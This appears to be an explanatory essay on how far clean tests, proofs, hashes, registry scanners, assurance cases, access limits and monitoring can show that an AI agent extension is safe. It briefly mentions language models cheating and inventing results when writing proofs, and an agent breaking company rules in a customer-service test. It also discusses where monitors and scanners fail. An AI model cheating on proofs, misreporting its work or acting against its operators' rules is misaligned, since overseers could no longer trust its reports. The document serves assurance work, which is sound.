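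Repeating or reproducing a test can't settle a universal claim at all, as the Volkswagens' consistent laboratory results showed.

### Why agents rarely repeat themselves exactly

Tests of agents often give different results when repeated. Pandey and colleagues repeated 89 of their scans and got the same verdict 84% of the time, so about 14 verdicts changed. Their scanner gave each listing a threat score from 0 to 1 and labelled it suspicious from 0.50 and malicious from 0.70. Most of the changes were to listings already suspect and close to a threshold, where a small change in the score changes the label. But two listings went from benign to flagged. Pandey and colleagues put the consistency of benign labels at about 98%. At that rate, a second scan of all 5,971 benign listings would flag about 120 of them.

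Part of the variation is deliberate. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring the more probable ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same request should get the same reply.

In practice, repeating the same test on an agent can give a different result. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on agents that attempted a standard set of 500 programming problems ten times in each of 12 configurations. The share of problems solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs of the same configuration. Even at temperature 0, one agent's score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

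One cause is rounding. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, its answer for the sum of 100, 0.4 and 0.4 depends on the order of addition. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, then does the same again and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep many more digits, but the order of addition affects their results in the same way.

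The order of the additions can depend on other users' requests. Companies that run language models process several users' requests together in a batch, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the size of the batch can change how the chip groups its additions. The calculation may be perfectly predictable for a given batch, but users can't choose which batch their request joins. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the tiny numerical differences that result can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied.

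A single changed token can lead an agent to open a different file or run a different command, and its later actions depend on the result. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

Engineers can remove this cause by making the calculations add numbers in the same order for every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that does so. Testers who run a model on their own machines can use this software, but those who rent a company's model depend on the company to use it. Tools, websites and timing can still differ between runs.

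Stronger models have not solved the problem. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) examined five recent models on 66 command-line tasks. The models passed 180 times in the official runs, but in 68 of those cases (38%), the same model failed the same task at least once in five runs. The automatic graders were repeatable. When the researchers reran only the graders five times on agents' finished work from a different set of 108 tasks, every verdict was identical.

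Even the amount of variation was hard to measure. For one model, results varied on 25% of 87 tasks in one series of runs, but on 46% in another series that used 50 of the same tasks.

These two studies measured task completion rather than harm, but harm can vary from run to run for the same reasons. Suppose an agent saves the sales report in a company-wide folder in one run out of five. Two test runs will both be clean 64% of the time, leaving the tester with two matching results and no sign of the problem.

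Two test runs can also give the same verdict even though the behaviour differed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore distinguishes an agent that reaches the same outcome each time from one that also takes similar steps. An agent might produce the same sales report twice but read the salaries file in only one of the runs.

If a test were perfectly repeatable, 300 clean runs would be no more evidence of safety than one. Exact repetition is more useful after a harmful run, because the developer can replay the failure and check whether a repair worked.

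### Testing the same files

To reproduce a test, another team needs the same extension, the same tools and the same rules for judging the result. Pandey and colleagues did not publish their scan's prompts and scoring rules, so outsiders can't repeat it exactly, but they could scan the same listings with their own method. Agreement between the two methods would arguably be better evidence than an exact repetition, but it would not show whether the original scan was carried out correctly.

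The team also has to know that it has the same files, which it can check with a cryptographic hash. This is a short string, often of 64 characters, that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. If a tester publishes the hash of the version they tested, users can compare it with the hash of their own copy. The extra line in postmark-mcp 1.0.16 would have given it a different hash from version 1.0.15.

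A hash identifies a file but does not show what the file does. The version of the report skill that overwrites the March report has a hash too, and a user who checks it can learn that they have the faulty version only if somebody has already found the fault.

Many extensions also reach users in a compiled or compressed form that people can't easily read. A reviewer reads the source code instead, which is of little use if the author built the package from something else. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source and the same tools gets exactly the same package, byte for byte. Developers often have to remove small differences, such as the time of the build, which some tools write into the file. If several people independently build the package and their copies have the same hash as the published one, users have good reason to believe that the published package matches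 the source.

This would expose tampering with the author's build machine, but not harmful code in the source or a corrupted compiler that everybody had used. A skill made only of prose and scripts needs no build, so a hash of its folder is enough, though the hash doesn't cover the libraries, websites and language model it relies on.

Hashes help only if someone compares them. In guidance on plug-ins for Claude Code, the software company Red Hat (2026) warned that updates came with no pinned version or hash, so reinstalling a plug-in fetched whatever its author had most recently published. Some marketplaces do pin a reviewed version, but AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported in September 2026 that four major coding agents had not verified that the code they installed matched the pinned one.

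### Trying every case

Suppose the report skill's author changes the script so that each file name includes the year, and wants to know whether any two months between 2000 and 2099 could still get the same name. There are only 1,200 months in that period, so a program can generate and compare all the names in less than a second. If no two match, the author has settled the question for every month in the period.

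This is a proof, although it took no ingenuity. It works because the range is finite and small, and because the name depends only on the month and the year. The author can't learn that second fact from the 1,200 results. If the naming code also used the computer's language setting, two months might get the same name in a language the author hadn't tried. To rule this out, somebody has to read the code to see what it uses.

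The result also covers only what the test's author chose to check. A user who makes the March 2027 report twice will get the same name both times, and may still lose the earlier version.

### Proving a statement about every case

The author could prevent that loss by making the script check whether a file with the chosen name already exists before it saves a report. If one does, the script would add a number to the name and increase it until the name isn't in use, then save the report under that name.

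The claim is that saving a report never changes an existing file. The proof is short:

1. The script saves only after it has found that no file has the chosen name.
2. Saving under an unused name creates a new file and leaves the others alone.
3. Therefore saving never changes an existing file.

The argument covers an empty folder, a folder with a million reports, every spreadsheet and every earlier sequence of actions. No set of test runs could cover all of these. But the argument depends on several assumptions that the three lines leave out.

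One limit of a proof is that it shows only that the program meets its specification. "Saving never changes an existing file" is precise, but a script that saved a blank page every time would satisfy it. It also covers only the saving step, so the script could satisfy it and still delete old drafts in another step.

The proof also relies on a model of the environment, which assumes that nothing happens between checking the name and saving the file. If two copies of the script run at once, both may find the same name free, and the one that saves later will overwrite the other's report. The author can fix this by using an operating-system function that checks that the name is free and creates the file in a single step. The proof then has to assume that this function works correctly.

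Finally, somebody has to check the proof and run the program. Proofs about real software can be thousands of lines long, so researchers write them in a formal language and have a proof checker, such as Lean or Coq, verify each step. Most such proofs are about the source code, which a compiler then translates into instructions for a processor. A mistake in the compiler or the processor could produce behaviour that the proof rules out.

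Computer scientists call everything a proof takes for granted its trusted computing base. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) investigated what goes wrong there in three research systems. In each system, several servers keep copies of the same data that must stay consistent. Each came with a machine-checked proof that its servers followed the right rules, which are notoriously hard to program correctly.

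After more than eight months of reading and testing the code, they had found 16 bugs. None was in the proved rules themselves.

| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Specification, including its tests | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |

In one system, the connecting code assumed that a user's request would arrive in one piece. Networks often deliver a message in parts, and when that happened the server crashed. Another system assumed that the network would never deliver the same message twice. A repeated network message could replace new data with old, so a user might see a reply but not the message it answered. Two of the faults in the verification tools were worse in a way, because they could make the tools accept incorrect programs.

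Fonseca and colleagues also looked at known bugs in comparable systems without proofs and found many mistakes in the rules. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the contrast suggests that the proofs prevented the errors they were meant to prevent. Most of the remaining bugs were in a few hundred lines at the edge of each system. The researchers built tests for those edges that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

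### A compiler with a proof and compilers without

The same pattern appeared in an earlier study of compilers for C, a programming language that most operating systems use. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output. Since each program had only one correct output, any disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong.

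Comparing the outputs of different compilers solves the oracle problem, because nobody has to work out the right answer in advance. The comparison would miss a mistake that all the compilers shared. Knight and Leveson had found shared mistakes in their 27 versions of one program, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output.

Csmith's developers reported more than 325 compiler bugs in three years. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning. One was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve the meaning of the program. Csmith found six translation errors in an early stage that the proof did not cover. Two more bugs arose because a model of a processor left out the maximum size of a number in one kind of instruction. The assembler, a separate program, caught the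 oversized numbers before they could do damage.

All the other compilers also had bugs in the middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster. Csmith found none in CompCert's middle stages, which the proof covered. After CompCert's developers dealt with the earlier bugs, the equivalent of six years of testing on one processor found no wrong translations in the version then under development.

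Later, John Regehr, who had helped to build Csmith, ran a million random programs through a newer version of CompCert and through GCC and Clang, two widely used compilers without such a proof. CompCert made no errors, and GCC made one, which its developers soon fixed. A few weeks later, another million programs, run with different settings for CompCert, revealed no errors in any of the three.

By the rule of three, that second run bounds each compiler's error rate at about three in a million for the kind of programs Csmith generates. The test results no longer gave any reason to prefer CompCert, but only CompCert had a proof covering programs that Csmith had not generated. Testing revealed that the proof's model of the processor was incomplete, which the proof itself could not have shown. Csmith's clean runs can't prove that CompCert's remaining assumptions are right, but they are the best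 available check on them.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

If proofs are so much stronger than tests, it would be convenient to have a program that could read any extension and decide whether it was safe. The American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1951 that this is impossible in general:

No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

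Some programs never delete the user's files and others do, but no algorithm can decide which is true of every program. If somebody wrote a checker that could read any program and always return the right verdict, an author could write a program that runs the checker on a copy of its own code. The program would delete the user's files if the verdict was "never deletes files", and stop without doing anything if the verdict was "deletes files". The checker would be wrong in both cases, so a checker that is always right can't exist.

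Strictly, the theorem is about programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a checker could in principle go through them all, but a single kilobyte of memory has 2<sup>8,192</sup> states, which makes this hopeless as a general method.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but leaves open whether somebody can find a proof for a particular program. The three-line argument about saving reports is such a proof, and CompCert's is a much larger one.

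A checker can also be useful without being right about every program, if it is allowed to reject the difficult ones. Linux uses such a checker for eBPF programs, which are small programs that users can load into the core of the operating system, where a fault might crash the whole computer. Before a program can run, a verifier follows the paths through its code and tracks the values each variable could have. It rejects the program unless it can establish that the program will finish and will use only the memory it is allowed.

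The verifier therefore rejects some harmless programs, which programmers then have to rewrite more simply. But if the verifier has no faults, every program it accepts should have the properties it checks. Those properties are narrow, so a program that finishes on time and stays within its memory can still count the wrong thing or record information the user would rather keep private.

Restricting the language can make checking easier still. If a host accepted only scripts in a language with no command for deleting or overwriting files, it could rule out those actions by confirming that a script was written in that language, without predicting what the script would do. This check concerns the script's text, and Rice's theorem applies only to questions about behaviour.

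### Proofs written by AI

Still, few programs come with a proof. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes this to the effort involved, since experts have had to write the proofs by hand. AI has begun to change this. The researchers gave an ordinary coding agent, Claude Code, one intermediate result at a time and let it write the whole proof in Coq.

Other work has applied proof to substantial programs. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) used AI to write specifications, programs and proofs for more than thirty algorithms, including the Hopcroft–Tarjan test, a difficult algorithm that checks whether a network would stay connected after losing any two of its points. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) has AI solve competitive programming problems in the language Rust and translates the solutions into Lean. An AI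 prover then tries to prove or disprove that each solution meets its specification. A disproof is just as valuable to a user, because it proves that the program is wrong.

A user doesn't have to trust the language model that wrote a proof, even though models make mistakes and sometimes cheat. Lean has a small core program, called the kernel, that checks each step and rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it. An extension's author could therefore publish a proof with the script, and the user's computer could check it without relying on the author's honesty. Checking a proof usually takes much less work than finding one. The agent skill format doesn't require a proof or anything similar.

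Proofs could also help with updates. The agents in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) rewrote programs to run faster and proved that the new versions were equivalent to the old ones. If the report skill's author did the same for a new version of its script, earlier evidence about the script's results would still apply. A tester would only need to recheck what the proof left out, such as speed.

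The kernel can't check whether the statement is the one people need. _A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean_ (2026) reports that language models at first invented supporting results that did not exist and left gaps in proofs they couldn't finish. For a later revision, Claude Opus 5.5 added the main theorems about the program's correctness, with proofs that Lean accepted. The researchers reviewed every change, and they note that a human still has to check that the theorems express the intended properties.

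This matters because a statement can be true, proved and useless. Consider the original report skill, which overwrote the March report. A model could prove the following about it:

If the output folder is empty, saving a report never changes an existing file.

Lean would rightly accept the proof, but the condition limits the claim to the one situation in which the fault can't occur. The thirty test runs in fresh containers had the same limitation. A hurried reader might see a machine-checked theorem about not changing existing files and assume that the March report was safe.

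### Why a skill's instructions are harder to prove things about

A proof about a program relies on each line having a definite effect. Programming languages don't always guarantee this. The 1999 standard for C lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as letting certain calculations exceed the largest number the computer can store. Once a program does one of these things, the standard no longer limits how the compiler may treat it. In another 52 situations, the compiler can choose between several options. Yang and colleagues had to keep their random programs from depending on either kind of behaviour, because otherwise two correct compilers could produce different results.

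The C standard at least lists the behaviour it leaves open. The instructions in an agent skill are written in a natural language such as English, which has no standard that fixes the effect of each sentence. "Save the report where the team can find it" could mean the shared drive, a project folder or an email to everyone. A person would decide using their knowledge of the office, while an agent uses its training and what it finds on the computer. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) investigates ambiguous instructions, randomness and changes of plan as possible reasons why an agent succeeds at a task one time and fails at it another.

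We could give the sentence an exact meaning by defining it as whatever a particular model does in response. A language model is a program that does arithmetic on a fixed set of numbers, so a claim about its replies to every possible text is mathematical and may have a proof. But researchers don't seem to have a practical way to find such proofs for models with billions of parameters. A proof would also apply only to that model, which the host's developer might replace the following month. Unless the model's operator has dealt with the effects of batching, the same text doesn't always produce the same reply.

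Another approach is to translate the instructions into a formal language and prove something about the translation. AI can draft the translation, much as it drafts specifications for Dafny. But the proof would apply to the formal version, and the agent would still be reading the English one. A proof checker cannot confirm that the two mean the same thing, because the English version has no exact meaning.

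Proving things about the code around the prose is more practical. If the agent can save files only through the script's new saving step, it can't overwrite the March report, however it interprets the instructions. This guarantee doesn't hold for an agent with a shell, which can overwrite a file without running the skill's script.

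## What can be claimed about an extension that passed its tests?

Few extensions come with a proof. Users usually have only a record of clean runs, and somebody has to turn that record into a statement other people can rely on. For the report skill, an accurate one might be:

> On 1 December 2026, an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 used version 1.2 of the report skill on 30 spreadsheets. Each run took place in a new container with an empty output folder and lasted less than a minute. The logs showed no use of the planted passwords and no change to any existing file.

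This claim specifies the version tested, the inputs, the environment, the duration, the harms the testers looked for and how they looked. A stronger claim needs evidence beyond the logs. The shorter claim "the skill doesn't overwrite files" is false, because version 1.2 still overwrites the March report if the folder already contains one.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The skill overwrote no files in these 30 runs | Complete logs and a reliable oracle |
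| It overwrites files in fewer than 10% of uses | Also, independent runs that resemble real use |
| It cannot overwrite files | A restriction that the host enforces, or a proof |

Even the weakest claim depends heavily on the oracle. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, applied several checks to 456 published runs of a customer-service test for agents at a phone company. The test's own oracle checked outcomes and failed 231 runs. Also checking the agents' actions against the company's rules raised the number of flagged runs to 391. In one run the original oracle passed, the agent read that a customer's contract had ended and restored the phone line anyway.

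Two further checks raised the total to 407, so the new checks together had flagged 176 of the 225 runs that originally passed. A flag doesn't always mean that the agent did harm. Huang also doesn't count the remaining 49 runs as evidence that the agent followed the rules, since another check might flag some of them.

### The verdicts that users see

Registries and scanners usually display a word or a score instead of a full statement. ClawHub, the skill registry for the OpenClaw agent, gives each skill an audit status. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* defines "Pass" as "No visible issue above low risk was found" and describes audits as "not a guarantee that a release is risk-free". This wording is careful, but a user who sees only "Pass" could easily take it to mean more.

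The audit examines the submitted files and mainly checks whether a skill's name, description, requested access and contents fit together as users would expect. The report skill would probably pass, because it needs file access to make reports. The audit could miss the overwriting fault, which requires no unusual access. ClawHub also has separate statuses for audits that are unfinished or have failed. Like SkillSentry's "unresolved" verdict, these prevent an incomplete check from being mistaken for a clean result.

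NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, one of the scanners ClawHub uses, adds up points for the problems it finds and labels any total up to 20 "SAFE". Sending data to an outside address is a medium-severity problem worth 10 points, and the scanner multiplies the score by 1.3 if the skill contains scripts. A skill whose script sends data out therefore scores 13 and is labelled "SAFE" if the scanner finds nothing else. That may often be right, since many useful skills have to send data somewhere, but somebody still needs to check the address. The scanner also never runs the skill, which NVIDIA lists as a limitation.

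Cisco warns in the documentation for its *Skill Scanner* that "No findings ≠ no risk" and that the scanner "does not certify security". But the scanner also returns a value called "is_safe", which another program can act on without anyone reading the warning. When Truong-Le and colleagues tested the scanner with a language model added, this value marked a malicious skill called emotion-bird as safe, despite several medium-severity findings.

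Large numbers can also make a result look stronger than it is. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Security audits* page for ClawHub gave "62/62 vendors flagged this skill as clean" as an example of what users might see. The scanners may share the same weaknesses, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than 62 independent tests would be. When OpenClaw announced its partnership with the scanning service VirusTotal, it explained that harmful instructions in ordinary language won't match a virus signature. If all 62 scanners relied on such signatures, they could all miss the same harmful sentence.

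The same announcement contained the warning "A clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe", although ClawHub would automatically approve skills with a "benign" result. ClawHub later flagged another publisher's scanner skill for recommending automatic approval of anything that scored as safe. ClawHub advised users to treat a clean scan as "one signal, not a guarantee". A registry that handles thousands of submissions may need to automate some decisions, but users may then mistake a listing for a recommendation.

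Some companies use stronger words. Gen Digital's *Trusted skills verified by Gen Threat Labs* answers the question "How do I know if a skill is safe?" with "That's exactly what Agent Trust Hub does." The service checks for malicious patterns, suspicious network calls and known vulnerabilities, but these checks cover only part of safety. NVIDIA calls some of its own skills "verified" after scanning and signing them and documenting their limitations. Like a hash, the signature identifies the files but doesn't show that they are harmless.

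Pandey and colleagues suggest a more informative label, which would list what a skill can do, the evidence for this and any uncertainty, and would apply only to the version the assessor inspected. Their example is a hypothetical skill that reads a report and uses a stored key to send it to an outside service. The label would prompt the reviewer to check how sensitive the report is, what the key permits and whether the destination is authorised. Pandey and colleagues have not built such a system, so nobody knows yet whether it would improve users' decisions.

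### Building an assurance case

Engineers who need to justify a broader claim write an assurance case, a structured argument that a system has a certain property. When that property is safety, they often call it a safety case. The usual method, described in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), is to divide the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly. They also write down their assumptions. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. AI developers have recently begun to use them too.

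Early safety cases for AI models relied heavily on tests. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) objected that these tests depended on assumptions that developers often left unstated. For example, testers had to assume that they had thought of every important kind of harm and had brought out everything the model could do. A companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, shows how badly the second assumption can fail. In its first evaluation, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one kind. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

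Barnett and Thiergart argued that developers should publish and justify their assumptions, and that unless they do, nobody should draw conclusions beyond the specific tests. The same applies to testing an extension. A clean run is evidence only about harms the tester looked for and the extension had an opportunity to cause.

Suppose a company wants to argue that version 1.2 of the report skill is safe enough for its monthly sales reports next year. Nobody there knows about the overwriting fault. A short assurance case might contain four smaller claims:

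| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The skill can't send sales figures outside the company | The host runs it in a container with no network access | No fault in the container lets data out |
| It can't change or delete earlier reports | The host lets it read earlier reports but not alter them, and gives it a new folder for each new report | The skill has no other way to reach those files |
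| It leaves rows out of fewer than 1% of reports | 300 clean runs on a random sample of last year's spreadsheets, with a separate program checking the totals | Next year's spreadsheets will be similar, and the checking program detects missing rows |
| The company will use what it tested | Matching hashes for the skill and its libraries, and a fixed model version | The model's supplier won't change the model without changing the version name |

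The test runs are the main evidence only for the claim about missing rows. No number of test runs can show that next year's spreadsheets will be similar to the ones tested. Someone in the sales department may know that the company is about to start selling in Japan, which could bring in larger figures and a new file format.

The claim can also be true of a skill with a rare fault. If one spreadsheet in 1,000 contains the number that the script treats as the end of the data, the skill will delete rows from one report in 1,000, but there is a 74% chance that all 300 test runs will be clean. A company that can't accept that risk needs many more runs or a different kind of evidence, such as a review of the part of the script that deletes rows.

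The argument also depends on the company having thought of every serious harm. Suppose a spreadsheet has a hidden column of customers' names, and the skill prints them in a report that goes to all staff. None of the four claims covers this, so they could all be true while the main claim is false. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that some doubt usually remains even when much of a safety case is well supported.

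Several pieces of evidence can share an assumption. A second set of 300 runs on last year's spreadsheets would lower the bound on missing rows, but it would be no better as evidence of how the extension handles sales in Japan. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against combining evidence without considering whether it shares assumptions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) recommends recording who is responsible for each condition. Here the IT department could be responsible for the container, and the sales department for reporting any change in the spreadsheets.

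A safety case can still become a paperwork exercise that justifies a decision somebody has already made, which Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety". They also criticise AI safety cases that rely on developers having found nothing wrong when a system was ready for release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and that testing is only one part of that work. For an extension, the most useful design decision is often how much access to give it.

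### Why limiting access changes the argument

In the company's case, nobody has found the overwriting fault, but it is harmless to the March report. The script may try to save over the old report, but the host will block it. The user may get an error message and no new report, but the day's corrections survive.

Cutting off the network works the same way. If the host reliably blocks it, the following is true:

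for every input i, external state e and history h, B(i, e, h) sends nothing over the network.

This claim has the same form as the safety claim that tests could not establish, but it covers only one kind of harm. Nobody has to find the trigger or even know whether there is one, because an extension that met it would try to cause the harm and fail. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* includes a general result of this type, in which isolation makes certain guarantees hold whatever the agent calculates or requests.

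The security principle of least privilege is to give a program only the access its task requires. The skill format's optional tool list grants approval in advance but does not restrict access, so it does not enforce this principle.

Few authors include a list, and those who do often get it wrong. Pandey and colleagues could read the settings of 6,061 listings, and only 770 of these (13%) included a tool list. They compared each list with what the skill's files suggested it could do:

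| Accuracy of the tool list | Listings | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the files | 166 | 22% |
| Only left out abilities | 300 | 39% |
| Only included unnecessary ones | 147 | 19% |
| Did both | 157 | 20% |

59% of the lists understated what the skill could do, most often by leaving out running shell commands and using the network. The comparison depends on a language model's reading of the files, so some mismatches may be mistakes, but test runs also found omissions. Of the 91 listings with a tool list that used a comparable ability during a run, 54 used one that their list had omitted.

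A skill's tool list can mislead a reviewer if it leaves out tools the skill uses, although the agent may still ask before using them. If it lists more tools than the skill needs, the user loses confirmation requests they might have wanted. The format has no term for reading passwords, so a list cannot show that a skill does this. Leaving an ability off the list does not block a skill from using it, as it would for a browser add-on, so a user who wants an enforced limit has to set it in the host.

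### What access limits leave open

An access limit works only as well as it is enforced. Huang discusses gates, which check each action an agent proposes and refuse forbidden ones. A gate can guarantee that a forbidden action never happens, but only if every relevant action passes through it and the facts it checks are still true when the action takes place. If the report skill runs in a sealed container but the agent has an ordinary shell outside it, instructions in the skill could lead the agent to send the spreadsheet through that shell.

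Data can also leave through another extension. The container might stop the report skill from using the network, but a backup skill might upload the finished reports to a public folder. The first claim in the assurance case would still be true of the report skill alone, even though the company's figures had become public. To prevent this, the company has to limit the agent and all its extensions together.

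Gates can't make an agent do something it has left undone, either. A gate can block an agent from deleting a draft, but blocking actions won't make the agent warn the user that a spreadsheet has missing rows.

Access that the task requires is the hardest to limit. The report skill needs exchange rates, which it can't download without network access. The host could download them once a day and save them in a file for the skill to read. If the host instead lets the skill contact the exchange-rate website, the skill could include sales figures in a request, and the website's operator could read them even though the skill had contacted only an approved address.

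Some tasks have no such alternative. An email extension has to send email, so blocking the network would make it useless. The host could ask the user to approve every recipient. This would have exposed the extra address in postmark-mcp if the check covered the message actually sent, but it would not stop an extension from sending a confidential attachment to an approved recipient.

### When clean tests are enough

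Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests are useful even though they can't prove safety. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has that ability, and they recommend running evaluations even when developers can't justify the assumptions needed to infer safety. A tester who catches the report skill sending out a planted password has good reason to block it, whatever other tests might have missed. The sandbox studies also found that running skills helped to separate malicious ones from harmless ones that looked suspicious.

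Tests can also check the other evidence in an assurance case. Before relying on the container, the company can run a harmless program inside it that tries to contact an outside address. If the message arrives, the network block has failed and the company's first claim is wrong. If it doesn't arrive, the company has ruled out some simple mistakes but still has to rely partly on the container's design.

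Some argue that good tests are enough in practice, since people use unproved software every day and most of it works well enough. This is reasonable if failures are accidental and quick to correct. After 300 clean runs, the 1% bound on the report skill's failure rate still allows two or three failures a year. If each takes ten minutes to notice and correct, that is about 25 minutes a year, and few companies would pay for a proof to avoid it.

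But if the skill can also read the payroll files and use the network, a single failure could expose everyone's salary, even after the same 300 clean runs. An attacker might also have chosen a trigger that couldn't occur during testing, in which case the 1% bound doesn't apply. Good tests are therefore enough only when something else, usually the host, limits the damage from whatever they missed.

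### Monitoring after installation

Monitoring an extension in use lets the company observe it with real files, accounts and histories. VirusTotal (2026) offers a plug-in for OpenClaw, VT-sentinel, that watches the folders an agent uses and scans new files. It can isolate known malicious files and block suspicious programs. To avoid uploading private text, by default it checks instruction files only against a database of known files, so a newly written instruction file won't have a match.

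A malware scanner is also unlikely to flag the report skill for saving a document, even if the document replaces an old one. To catch that, the company could record every file the skill changes and keep the previous version. Someone who noticed that the March corrections had disappeared could then restore them in a minute. Monitoring can't undo a leak of sales figures this way, so it needs to block such actions before they finish.

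Blocking too much can make an extension unusable, but users who are asked to decide each time get used to the warnings and stop reading them, as Pandey and colleagues point out. Pandey and colleagues leave open whether monitoring can identify harmful actions during ordinary use and stop them without disrupting legitimate work.

Registries can monitor skills as well. In the VirusTotal announcement, OpenClaw said it would rescan all active skills every day. Rescanning could catch a harmful update, or an old harmful file that only an improved scanner recognises. However, it protects people who already have the skill only if somebody warns them or removes the skill from their computers. It also can't detect harm that depends on files and notes stored only on a user's computer.

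### Deciding what to retest

Tests also need repeating when part of the deployment changes. Huang lists the parts that can affect an agent's behaviour, including the model, its instructions, its tools and permissions, and the environment it works in. Repeating the 300 runs after each of a year's 240 library releases would take 1,200 hours at a minute per run. Holding the updates and testing them together once a month would take 60 hours a year, but any security holes in the old libraries would stay open until the next test.

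*Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) treats a similar choice as finding the set of evidence that supports the necessary claims and takes the fewest resources to gather. Somebody first has to decide which old evidence still applies, and the assurance case helps because it links each claim to its evidence. If the company changes the language model, it has to repeat the 300 runs, because the new model may interpret the skill's instructions differently. The network block and the protection for old reports don't depend on the model, so the evidence for them remains valid.

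Giving the skill access to the company's shared drive weakens the case that it is safe. The runs on old spreadsheets may still be a good guide to missing rows. But if the drive has outside users, the company can no longer argue that the skill can't send figures out, and if the drive contains earlier reports, it can no longer argue that the skill can't change them. The company needs to add new restrictions before it runs new tests.

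*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) recommends tracking changes in an agent's authority and events that would invalidate the argument. For the report skill, the company could list these events in advance, such as a new file format, a new extension with network access, or the supplier withdrawing the tested model. If a user finds a report with missing rows, the developer can add that spreadsheet to the test set and fix the script. The 300 earlier runs covered only the old version, so the company has to test the repaired version before it can make the same claim.
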